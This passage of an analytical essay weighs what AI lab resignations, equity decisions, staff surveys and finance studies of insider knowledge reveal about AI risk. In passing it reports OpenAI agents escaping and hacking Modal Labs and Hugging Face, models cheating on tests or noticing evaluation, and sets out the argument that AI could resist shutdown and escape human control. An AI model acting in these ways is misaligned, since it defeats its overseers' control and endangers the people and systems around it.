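| Jan Leike, OpenAI (May 2024) | A long disagreement with the leadership over priorities | Alignment research at Anthropic | Over three years; lost any unvested shares but joined a lab that also pays in equity |
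| Miles Brundage, OpenAI (October 2024) | Wanted more independence and more freedom to publish | Founded AVERI, which works on outside audits of AI labs | Six years; his older equity had probably vested |
| Igor Babuschkin, xAI (August 2025) | Wanted to support AI safety research and startups | Founded an investment firm | About two years; a founder's stake |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic (February 2026) | Found it hard to act on his values in a world with many crises | Hoped to study poetry | At least two years; any unvested shares, nine months before the listing |
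| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI (February 2026) | Advertising in ChatGPT | Research and writing | Two years; any unvested shares |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, xAI (February 2026) | Wu wanted a "next chapter"; Ba wanted to rethink the big picture | Neither named a new employer when he left | Since 2023; founders' stakes |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI (March 2026) | A Pentagon deal announced before the company had settled its limits | A break, then more work on robots | 16 months; any unvested shares |

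The last column is rough because people who leave rarely publish what they gave up, as Kokotajlo did.

Leike's complaint comes closest to being about catastrophic risk. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune called that post nearly identical to Coxon's, but Leike thought another lab would do better, while Coxon had already tried another lab and left the industry.

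Hitzig objected to a business model. ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* gives the title of her New York Times essay as "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." She feared that advertising built on people's private conversations could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent" (CNN, 2026). That charge is serious, and it would stand even if AI never became much more capable than it was then.

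Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, warned in his resignation letter that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, including AI. The warning was not about AI alone, though his job made it sound that way. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that he gave no specific reason for leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". An outsider can't tell from that sentence whether Anthropic had done something wrong.

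Brundage's departure is the hardest to explain by problems at one company. In his farewell, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AI as capable as people, and that the world wasn't ready either. He then went to work on a problem all the labs share. According to 不懂经, he doesn't want companies to evaluate themselves.

Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February 2026, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Two of them, Wu and Ba, gave no safety complaint when they left. Ba even predicted that AI would begin to improve itself within a year, and was excited about it. Elon Musk said that he had reorganized the company and had to part with some people, so some of the departures may not have been voluntary. Babuschkin, who did talk about safety, was the second founder to quit in 2025, after Christian Szegedy, according to Wayt's *Elon Musk's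 xAI Runs on Ex-Google Talent*. Founders also leave AI startups easily. Axios' *AI startup founders are in flux* points out that they can often sell shares early, and that unvested equity doesn't hold people when almost every other AI startup looks lucrative too.

Sutskever's case shows that farewell notes can mislead. His post suggested that he left on excellent terms, but six months earlier he had voted to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive. In 2025 he confirmed in testimony that he had sent directors a memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Even so, his complaint was about Altman's honesty, and he went on to found a company whose only product is meant to be superintelligence.

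### Protest over military use

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI then made its own deal with the Pentagon. Hundreds of employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their leaders to keep the same limits as Anthropic. Kalinowski, who ran OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March. She wrote that AI had an important role in national security, but the company should have deliberated longer over surveillance without a judge's approval and weapons that kill without human approval. Altman told employees who raised concerns about the Pentagon work, "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to The Decoder.

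Google's staff had protested in much the same way in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a letter opposing it, and about a dozen resigned. The software labeled vehicles in videos, and nobody thought it might end humanity. Since employees protested just as hard against a far weaker technology, their protests in 2026 are very weak evidence that AI has become more dangerous, though they are decent evidence of what staff will tolerate from a particular employer.

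### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. It gave Sutskever and Leike four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling superintelligence, and promised them 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Less than a year later, both had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month that the company had never delivered the promised 20%.

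Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported that some of those who remained at OpenAI had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects, and that the company set up a new safety and security committee. OpenAI described the change as a way to spread the work more widely through its research. That is possible, and safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may well have more influence than a separate group.

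But a team with its own budget and a leader near the top of the company can keep working on a ten-year problem while everyone else prepares for a launch. On a product team, the same people need permission from a manager whose main job is the launch. Outsiders should look at what happened to the safety researchers' computing power and publications. Kokotajlo told Goldman that people trying to publish on the risks of advanced AI had met a "chilling effect". OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team when Brundage left that October, and a small Mission Alignment team in February 2026. One reorganization might have been routine, but after three in under two years, it is fair to suspect that the company doesn't much want safety teams with independent standing.

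None of this shows how hard alignment is or how dangerous AI is. Google DeepMind similarly moved most of the researchers behind AlphaFold2, its prizewinning system for predicting protein shapes, to other projects, including its Gemini models. Outsiders took that as evidence that Google wanted better products rather than as evidence about proteins. If OpenAI had closed the Superalignment team because alignment had turned out to be easy, or hopeless, Leike would have had little reason to keep working on it at Anthropic.

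### How many people normally leave

Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that OpenAI had gone from about 30 people to about 16 working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI able to do most economically valuable work. He said the decline wasn't coordinated: "I think it's just people sort of individually giving up." An OpenAI spokesperson didn't address the number, but replied that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

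To judge whether 14 departures is a lot, an outsider needs to know how often people ordinarily leave. One guide is SignalFire's (2025) two-year retention figures, which come from LinkedIn profiles. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports a later count by the data company Zeki of how many researchers and engineers each lab hired for every one who left.

| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly rate of leaving this implies | Hires per departure |
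|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 (2025) |

A company that hires quickly will score well in the last column even if many people leave. Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff grew about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, about 7 people left Anthropic and 21 left OpenAI for every 100 such employees at the start of the year. OpenAI's departure rate was therefore about three times Anthropic's, a slightly smaller gap than the one between the raw ratios.

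At a turnover rate of 18% a year, OpenAI would have lost about 4 of its 30 safety researchers in the first eight months of 2024. Sherwood News' *OpenAI's leadership is in upheaval, but overall turnover looks shockingly low* found that only 41 of the 702 employees who had signed a letter supporting Altman in November 2023, about 6%, had left by September 2024. At that rate, OpenAI would have lost about 2 safety researchers. But the signers were probably more loyal than average, and the count relied on LinkedIn profiles, which go out of date, so 4 is the fairer comparison. Even by that comparison, safety staff left at more than three times the ordinary rate.

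Not all of them left for the same reasons. Kokotajlo's list of departures includes John Schulman, a co-founder who succeeded Leike as head of alignment research and left for Anthropic three months later. Schulman wrote that he wasn't leaving because of a lack of support for alignment research, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to it. He may have been polite, as Sutskever was. If he meant it, at least one of the 14 departures isn't evidence against OpenAI.

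The comparison between labs is the best evidence for the fourth view. Safety researchers left OpenAI in large numbers, and several went to Anthropic, which kept its staff unusually well. The two labs were building much the same technology and their researchers read the same papers, so if people mainly left because of what they had learned about AI, both labs should have lost them at similar rates. Something about OpenAI has to explain the difference. The comparison isn't clean, because SignalFire's figures cover all employees and Anthropic's rising value also gave people a reason to join and stay. But a general fear of AI can't explain why people left one lab for the other.

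### What a move to another lab shows

SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to go from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to go from DeepMind to Anthropic. Larger companies have more people to lose, so part of that imbalance would exist even if the labs were equally attractive. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went straight to one of three rivals, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

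Such moves are evidence against the old employer at most, and often not against its safety record. Current and former DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers, low morale, frustration at Google's place in the AI race, and the chance to own OpenAI or Anthropic stock before a public listing. Some had joined to do research and didn't want to build products for Google. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish. Even moves to Anthropic are ambiguous, since a source told Axios that Dario Amodei worried about recruits who came for the money rather than the mission.

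The largest threat to resign in the industry's history was made in support of Altman, whom OpenAI's board had just fired, and had nothing to do with danger either. All 702 people in Sherwood's sample signed the letter threatening to quit. They said they might follow Altman to Microsoft, where they would have gone on building the same technology.

Moving to another lab doesn't show that a person is calm about AI. Someone who wants to make powerful models safe needs powerful models to study and many chips. Fortune (2026) noted that even well-funded new labs may struggle to get enough computing power. A frightened alignment researcher therefore has few places to go, and most of them are frontier labs.

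The next job is still the best single clue to what a resignation means. A researcher who distrusts only OpenAI can go to Anthropic, which will probably pay just as well. Someone who could have done that but leaves the industry instead must have an objection that changing employers wouldn't resolve. Coxon and Wu each tried both companies before giving up on them, which suggests that the problem is the race between the labs as well as how any one of them behaves. The fourth view is too narrow on that point. But a complaint about the whole industry is still about people's conduct, and an outsider still has to ask how dangerous the technology is.

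### How a careless company adds to the danger

Critics of this view reply that the danger of a technology depends partly on the companies running it, just as a reactor is more dangerous when its operator skips inspections. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) quoted Coxon saying that AI systems were getting faster very quickly, that researchers didn't yet know how to control them, and that they might not find out in time "if we keep racing". The first two points are about the technology and the last is about the companies, and his fear depends on all three.

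Invented numbers show how the two combine. Suppose there is a 30% chance that superhuman AI will escape human control unless its builder takes good precautions. A careful lab's precautions work 90% of the time and a careless lab's 50%. If five labs build such systems, and their precautions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one system escapes is:

five careful labs = 30% × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 12%  
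four careful labs and one careless lab = 30% × (1 − 0.9⁴ × 0.5) ≈ 20%

An outsider who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous, and then learns that one lab is careless, should raise their estimate of the risk from 12% to 20%, even though they have learned nothing new about AI itself. If they had started with a 0.1% chance, the same news would raise their estimate from about 0.04% to about 0.07%. Evidence of carelessness, such as Leike's resignation, should therefore worry people who already think AI is dangerous, but it gives everyone else little reason to agree with them, because it isn't evidence for the 30% starting estimate.

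David Robinson argued in The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, that company conduct and the technology's risks are connected. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he had led work on its framework for preparing for severe risks and had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve major releases. He described a culture of constant sprints, in which people released a model, found the problems and then fixed them. That works for ordinary software because a company can repair most mistakes in the next version. He thought frontier labs should run more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where one person's slip doesn't lead to disaster, but the rush of releases left him and his colleagues little time to consider such a change. His complaint is about conduct, but its seriousness depends on his view that some mistakes with this technology may be impossible to undo.

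Resignations can also make a careless lab worse, because the lab loses some of the pressure to be careful when its most cautious people go to a competitor. In the example above, if their departure turns one of five careful labs into a careless one, the danger rises from 12% to 20%, while the lab that hires them may already have been careful. Leike may have made Anthropic safer by moving there, but the systems OpenAI builds without him could still escape.

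## Do employees know things that outsiders do not?

Anyone who treats an insider's behavior as evidence, whether Coxon's resignation or his colleagues' decision to stay, assumes that people inside a frontier lab know something about the danger that the public doesn't. If they don't, outsiders can learn no more about the danger from their career choices than from anyone else's.

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can directly check whether insiders know more than outsiders about catastrophic risk. Share prices are easier to study, because an employee who sells shares expecting bad news is proved right or wrong within months. Economists have followed thousands of firms to see how often employees are right. Their studies concern commercial prospects, so we can't learn from them whether AI is dangerous, but we can learn which kinds of behavior tend to reveal knowledge.

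### Trades that break a habit

Executives sell shares for many reasons unrelated to what they know about the company, such as a tax bill or a new house. *Decoding Inside Information* (Cohen, Malloy and Pomorski, 2012) filters out such sales using about two decades of the trading reports that officers, directors and large shareholders of US companies must file. It classes insiders who traded in the same calendar month three years running as routine, and other regular traders as opportunistic. A director who sells every April probably has a bill to pay, but one who suddenly sells in August may know something about the company that outsiders do not.

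A portfolio that copied the opportunistic traders earned 0.82% a month more than the risk of the shares would predict, or about 10% a year. Copying the routine traders earned essentially nothing extra. The best-informed opportunistic traders were non-executives who lived near the company, rather than top executives.

The result is less reliable for sales than for purchases. Later researchers found that much of the gap between the two kinds of sale came from shares that did unusually well after routine sales, rather than shares that did badly after opportunistic ones. This matters because nearly all known trades by AI executives are sales. The method also needs three years of trading history. Krishna Rao's $75 million sale in November was his first since Anthropic listed, so nobody could classify it, and the company's officers could not be sorted into the two groups before 2029.

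### What ordinary staff reveal together

The people who test AI models are mostly ordinary employees, who don't have to report their trades. But many US companies let employees buy shares at a discount through payroll deductions, and publish how many shares they issue this way. Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, found that the quarter of firms whose employees bought the most outperformed the quarter whose employees bought the least by 10% over the next year. According to NCEO's *New Research on ESPPs*, an early version of the study covered 460 firms that had run such plans for ten years. The average employee bought only about $1,630 of stock a year, so the prediction came from many small decisions.

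*Inside the Firm*, a 2025 dissertation, found a similar pattern in takeovers. The buyer's shares did better on the announcement when the target's employees had been buying more of their own company's stock.

The weakness of purchase data is that many employees never make a decision. *Money Left on the Table* found that only 30% of employees took part in plans that let them resell their discounted shares at once for a sure profit, worth $3,079 a year to the average employee. Those who took part were better educated, more familiar with stocks and less short of money. Employees also copy colleagues who work in the same city. So some of the Anthropic staff who kept their shares in this year's tender offer may have ignored the offer or copied their colleagues, without weighing up the company's future.

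Employee departures predicted lower stock returns in a study of large US companies. *Information Dispersion Across Employees and Stock Returns* (Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu, 2020) used the LinkedIn histories of 1.03 million people who had worked at the thousand or so largest listed US companies between 1985 and 2016. It calculated each firm's monthly rate of net departures, which is the number of people who left minus the number who joined, divided by headcount. The quarter of firms with the lowest rates returned 1.81% in the following month, while the quarter with the highest returned 1.52%. After adjusting for risk, the gap was 0.42% a month, or about 5% a year.

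Several details suggest that the employees had noticed something. Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did, and the movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers predicted them best. After heavy departures, firms' costs tended to rise, while their revenues showed no clear change. An engineer can see that a project is late and over budget long before the accounts show it. The figures could instead reflect what executives knew, since a firm in trouble fires people and stops hiring, but the executives' own share trades didn't fit that explanation.

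The sample included only about four leavers per firm in an average month. LinkedIn also overrepresents young, educated people in technology and finance, although that describes the staff of a frontier lab quite well. The effect was larger, at about 1.1% a month, in the three years after a company went public. Anthropic will be in that period until late 2029, so its shareholders might benefit from tracking how many of its engineers leave, as shown by their LinkedIn profiles.

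Changes in employees' opinions also predict stock returns. *Crowdsourced employer reviews and stock returns* (Green, Huang and colleagues, 2019) used about a million reviews from Glassdoor, a site where staff rate their employers from one to five stars. The study covered 1,238 firms from 2008 to 2016 and counted a firm only in quarters when it had at least 15 reviews. Over the next quarter, the fifth of firms whose ratings had risen most returned 0.74% a month more than the fifth whose ratings had fallen most. When the researchers sorted firms by the rating itself instead of the change, the gap mostly vanished, presumably because investors already knew which companies had long been popular with staff.

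Only current employees' reviews were predictive. Changes in their views of senior management and their own careers were informative, but changes in their views of work-life balance predicted nothing. *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) found that employees' stated outlook for their company predicts bad news more strongly than good news.

*Two Essays on Firm Value and Hedge Funds' Activism Impact* (Lou, 2022) also used Glassdoor data but, contrary to Green and colleagues, found that firms with high satisfaction earned extra returns. It is therefore less certain than Green and colleagues' study suggests that changes in employee ratings are more informative than their levels. The idea still makes sense in general, because people who already know the level can learn only from a change.

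### How much one company's staff can tell us

An edge of 0.42% a month can make an investor rich, but it is tiny for any single firm. Suppose a typical share's monthly return has a standard deviation of 8%, and compare one firm that is losing many people with one that is losing few. If their returns are otherwise independent, the firm that keeps its staff will do better in about 51.5% of months:

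likelihood ratio = 51.5% ÷ 48.5% ≈ 1.06

Investors profit from such weak evidence by betting on it across hundreds of firms for years. An outsider studying AI has only about five frontier labs to watch and can't rerun history.

The finance results still help an outsider decide what to watch. Anthropic's staff have been worried about AI since the company began, so one more worried employee there adds little information, like another five-star review for a firm that always gets them. An outsider would learn more if a previously calm group became alarmed, or if many people at several labs changed their behavior in the same few months.

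The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, looks like an event of that kind. A copy from the first day lists 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The Anthropic signers equaled about a tenth of the number of employees who held equity when the company listed. But nobody had asked the same people to sign the same statement in 2025, so we can only guess how much their willingness to sign had changed by 2026.

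### What lab staff see first

On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, which came out on September 3. OpenAI told reporters about the new model on September 8, according to Nolan, who also reported the training date. Employees who worked on it therefore knew about it at least 11 days before the public did, and probably much earlier, because such a project takes planning.

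An eleven-day lead would hardly matter to someone asking whether AI will kill everyone within ten years, though it would matter a good deal to someone trading shares.

The labs have also published some of their most alarming findings. Axios lists three from this year:

- **April 7:** Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades.
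- **June 4:** Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.
- **July 21:** OpenAI revealed the escape of its agents, which had hacked Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face.

Staff knew each of these things first, and the company chose when and how to tell everyone else. But outsiders who read the announcements carefully will eventually learn of many of the biggest events. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and anyone can now read about it.

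Outsiders find it much harder to learn about near misses than about accidents. Lab staff know which safety tests a model barely passed, which tests they shortened to meet a release date, and whether a fix removed a problem or only hid it. David Robinson's account of constant sprints at OpenAI is valuable because he had been responsible for the safety reports and would have seen such details. Some of what staff see must be reassuring, too. An engineer who watches a safeguard stop a hundred attacks has good evidence that it works. Staff who resign over safety concerns sometimes post about them, but she is unlikely to post about a safeguard that works.

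This kind of knowledge also goes out of date. Green and colleagues found that reviews by former employees predicted little, which is a reason for caution about a former researcher's opinion of a lab's current models. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, and whatever he learned there about unreleased systems now concerns models that are no longer advanced.

### What staff can't see

Working at a frontier AI company gives a researcher an advantage over outsiders in knowing what models have done, such as whether one hacked its way out of a test. It gives her much less of an advantage in forecasting whether superintelligence would kill us all, because nobody has built it.

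The main argument for the forecast is fairly old, and anyone can read it and look for flaws. Whatever goal an AI system has, it will usually achieve more of it if it stays switched on and gains resources, an idea that researchers call instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of this idea in 2008, a decade before the first GPT model. Training rewards behavior that people can check, so a system could behave well in training and still have goals that nobody intended. If that system were also far more capable than people, people might be unable to stop it.

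Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Axios that he expected humanity to lose control of superintelligence for good if anyone built it before alignment methods became more reliable, and that most people could then die. He joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee the same week, so his fear can't have come from anything the company has shown him as a director.

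Invented numbers show where private information helps. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 60% chance that someone builds superintelligence within a decade, a 50% chance that its builders then lose control of it, and a 40% chance that this kills everyone:

60% × 50% × 40% = 12%

Lab staff now persuade the outsider that progress is faster than it looks and that alignment methods are failing, which raises the first two figures to 80% and 70%:

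80% × 70% × 40% ≈ 22%

That is a large change, and the staff deserve to be heard on both points. But a skeptic could believe everything they said and still think the last figure should be 4%, because an AI that escaped control might have no reason or no means to kill everyone. The total would then be about 2%. Staff have no laboratory results on that last step, so outsiders have to judge the argument itself rather than defer to the staff's expertise. Experts in other fields have had the same problem. Bankers with excellent data on their own loans, for example, failed to foresee the crash of 2008.

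The division isn't exact. Models that notice when someone is testing them, or that cheat to improve a score, are early evidence about how more capable systems might behave. If models became more honest as they grew more capable, the public argument would look weaker, and lab staff would probably notice first. But even the companies can't yet quantify the risk. Former insiders told the New York City Council in October that humanity might lose control of AI, and one called it "more likely than not". OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, according to Gioino (2026), in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*. The likelier explanation is that they have no figure outsiders would find convincing, though lawyers may have advised them not to try.

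### Do insiders give higher estimates?

If the fear came mainly from private information, people inside the labs should be clearly more afraid than well-informed outsiders. The individual estimates don't show that. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high". Evan Hubinger's figure was also above 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023, has said 10% to 20%. But these people chose to speak, so surveys are a better guide.

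Most of the surveys are old. Those in the table below from 2020 to 2023 were done before AI agents broke into companies or did a large share of the labs' own research, and people may well answer differently today.

| Who answered | When | Response | What the question covered | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety and governance researchers | August 2020 | 75 of 135 | An existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% |
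| People working on long-term AI risk, some of them at OpenAI | May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended | 30% |
| Authors at leading machine learning conferences | 2022 | About 17% | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5% |
| Authors at leading AI conferences and journals | Late 2023 | 2,778 people, about 15% | Four versions of the extinction question | 5% for three versions, 10% for one |
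| Leaders in AI safety at a summit | February 2026 | 59 who let their answers be published | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

Of the five surveys, only *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (Bensinger, 2021) reported results for a frontier lab. Rob Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Nate Soares now leads. He asked two questions about how likely it was that the value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first asked about this happening because humanity had done too little technical safety research, and the second because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%. One respondent complained that a future far better than the present would count if it could have been far better still, so these figures are not estimates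 of the chance of extinction.

On the second question, the median was 70% at MIRI and 26% at OpenAI. MIRI has never trained a frontier model, while some OpenAI respondents could presumably use models that the public hadn't seen, so the group with less access was much more afraid. Its members had come to MIRI because they found the public arguments convincing, and their job was to develop those arguments further. The comparison is fragile because only five respondents said they worked at MIRI, the OpenAI group was also small, and no one listed DeepMind as their employer. It is still the closest thing to a direct test of whether the fear comes from access to models or from arguments, and the result suggests that it comes from arguments.

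Bensinger also published a prediction that turned out to be wrong. In 2017 he thought at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would put the chance of failure on a version of the first question above 10%. When he asked, 11 of the 19 safety and strategy researchers from those organizations (58%) put it that high. That someone who worked in the field could misjudge his colleagues by this much gives outsiders reason to be wary of any insider's claim about what everyone at the lab believes.

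A survey's results can depend as much on who receives it as on what they know. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covered a similar community nine months earlier, though without OpenAI or DeepMind, and found a median of 10%. Only one of the respondents who named an employer worked at MIRI. The format may also have lowered the answers, because respondents chose from a list with 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%.

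Machine learning researchers are a broader group, and most of them don't work on safety. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a report by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, found a median estimate of 5% for the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, the same as in 2016. Answers varied widely, with 48% of respondents saying at least 10% and a quarter saying zero. The median was also 5% for a question about extinction or disempowerment from any AI advance, but 10% for a question only about cases in which humans lose control of AI. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one. Evidently, many respondents had no settled estimate, and the wording of the question affected their answers.

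Critics made similar complaints about the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. Another researcher, who had ignored her invitation, suspected that such surveys attract junior people and those keen to be heard. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that 95% of those who started reached the last page, and that the medians would still be 5% if everyone who dropped out partway had been among the least worried. Neither point accounts for the roughly 85% who never started, whose views could be quite different.

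Nolan compared Hubinger's figure with the 10% from the 2022 survey, but this comparison understates how worried Hubinger is. His figure was for the death of everyone within ten years, while the survey set no deadline and also counted disempowerment. Hubinger was already close to this debate in 2021, when Bensinger thanked him for comments on the wording of his questions, so the difference may not come from what Hubinger has seen at Anthropic.

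*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides more direct evidence that the arguments matter. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that the least worried were the least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety. Only 21% of those surveyed had heard of instrumental convergence. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or people who are already worried may seek them out. In either case, worried and calm experts may differ mainly in what they have read, and anyone can read the same material.

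More recent surveys have asked different questions. When researchers could name the one thing that most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk, which shows that someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about something else. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development, though some of them may have been thinking of jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

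Nobody seems to have published a proper survey of current frontier lab staff. One would be cheap to run and could test Marks's impression that senior employees are more concerned. It would have to be anonymous, because 267 of the first 1,134 people to sign *Pacing the Frontier* withheld their names, even though several of their bosses had signed openly. Someone would also have to repeat it every year with the same wording, so that outsiders could see whether the answers changed when a new model came out.

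## Do people act on what they know about their own industry?

In 2005 thousands of people on Wall Street made their living from American mortgages, and few of them seemed to be preparing for a crash. An outsider who found their calm reassuring would have been badly wrong. Calm behavior is good evidence of safety only if insiders would notice a real danger and act on it.

Say 95% of insiders look calm when there is no danger. If there is one, and 90% of them notice it and 90% of those visibly act on it, then 19% still look calm:

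likelihood ratio for safety = 95% ÷ 19% = 5

If only 30% of insiders notice a danger and half of those act on it, 85% look calm and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so an outsider learns almost nothing from their calm. Employees' trades and departures predicted share returns in the studies, which suggests that some insiders notice bad news and act on it. But that was ordinary bad news, such as a project running late. The 2008 crash is a better test of how insiders behave before a disaster.

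### Mortgage traders and their own homes

Securitization means bundling loans into bonds and selling the bonds to investors. After the crash, many people suspected that the staff who securitized mortgages had known it was coming. Lawsuits turned up emails in which some of them called their own products garbage.

*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) tested whether people who worked in mortgage securitization saw the housing crash coming, by looking at how they bought and sold their own homes. A trader's bonus might depend on selling bonds he distrusted, but it didn't depend on whether he bought a house for himself. If he expected prices to collapse, he had good reason to sell any second home, or at least not to buy one.

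The study sampled 400 people from the attendance list of the securitization industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. They were mostly vice presidents and managing directors, close enough to the mortgages to understand how the bonds were priced. The researchers used public records to trace the homes each person had owned between 2000 and 2010, and did the same for two comparison groups with no special knowledge of housing. One was 400 stock analysts who didn't cover homebuilders, many of whom worked at similar firms and also had rising pay. The other was 400 lawyers outside real estate law, matched to the securitization staff by age and location.

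House prices in 20 large American cities doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30%. The table shows what the three groups did in the last years of the boom.

| Transactions per 100 homeowners | Securitization staff | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
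| Sold a home without replacing it, 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The securitization staff did not get out of housing early. In 2005 they bought extra or more expensive homes considerably more often than the analysts did, a gap too large to attribute to chance. They also bought more often than the lawyers, but that gap could be chance. The gap with the analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York, although the Californian comparison rests on only 52 people. Over the whole period, the securitization staff's housing portfolios returned 4.5 percentage points less than the analysts' after adjusting for age. People who sold mortgage bonds timed their own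 home trades worse than people who bought the bonds, which counts against the theory that the sellers knew the bonds were bad.

Cheng and colleagues checked several other explanations for the purchases. If the staff knew a crash was coming but had big bonuses to spend, they should have bought cautiously relative to their income, and there was little sign that they did. Many also sold their new homes during the crash, often after losing their jobs, so they had probably expected the good years to last. They hadn't passed the risk to their lenders by borrowing more, since the typical loan stayed at about 80% of the purchase price. But the researchers couldn't see every investment, so some people may have bet against housing in other ways. A few of the 400 people could also have seen the crash coming without changing the average much.

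The evidence from the emails is compatible with the evidence from the homes, because a trader can know that one bundle of loans is terrible and still not believe that house prices could fall everywhere at once. Similarly, an AI engineer might know that a particular model cheats on its tests but never have asked what would follow if every later model had the same defect and was far more capable.

So the traders probably did act on their beliefs, and the beliefs were wrong. An outsider in 2005 could have correctly concluded that they weren't worried, but couldn't have told from that whether they should have been.

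### Bank chief executives and their shares

The heads of the banks had even more at stake. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) covers 95 large American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held stock and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Over the next two years, more than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no share sales. The average loss on shares was $31.5 million, but a few very large fortunes raised that figure, and the median was $5.1 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also looked for contracts that would have protected the executives against a fall in the share price, and found none.

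Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price tended to do worse in the crisis, so a chief executive's large stockholding was not a reliable sign to shareholders that the bank would do well.

*The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) seems to contradict this. It reports that between 2000 and 2008, the top five executives at each of two failed investment banks took out about $1.4 billion (Bear Stearns) and $1 billion (Lehman Brothers) in cash bonuses and share sales. Executives at both banks sold shares every year, and between 2000 and 2007 they sold more than they still held in 2008.

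Richard Fuld, Lehman's chief executive, shows how both findings can be true. His remaining shares were worth $931 million at their peak and nothing after the bankruptcy. But he had started the period with stock and options worth about $301 million, and had taken out far more than that:

cash taken out = $62 million in bonuses + $461 million from shares = $523 million  
gain over the period = $523 million − $301 million = $222 million

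The man lost nearly everything he had in the company after the end of 2006, but he still came out $222 million ahead if you count from 2000.

The two teams agree that the executives didn't foresee their firms' collapse. Bebchuk and colleagues accept that executives who expected it would have sold everything they could in 2007. The teams disagree about incentives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the losses show that executives took risks they believed were good for shareholders. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that people who can cash out their gains every year have a reason to accept a higher chance of disaster later, even if they don't expect one, so the executives may have been sincere and still had too little reason to look for trouble.

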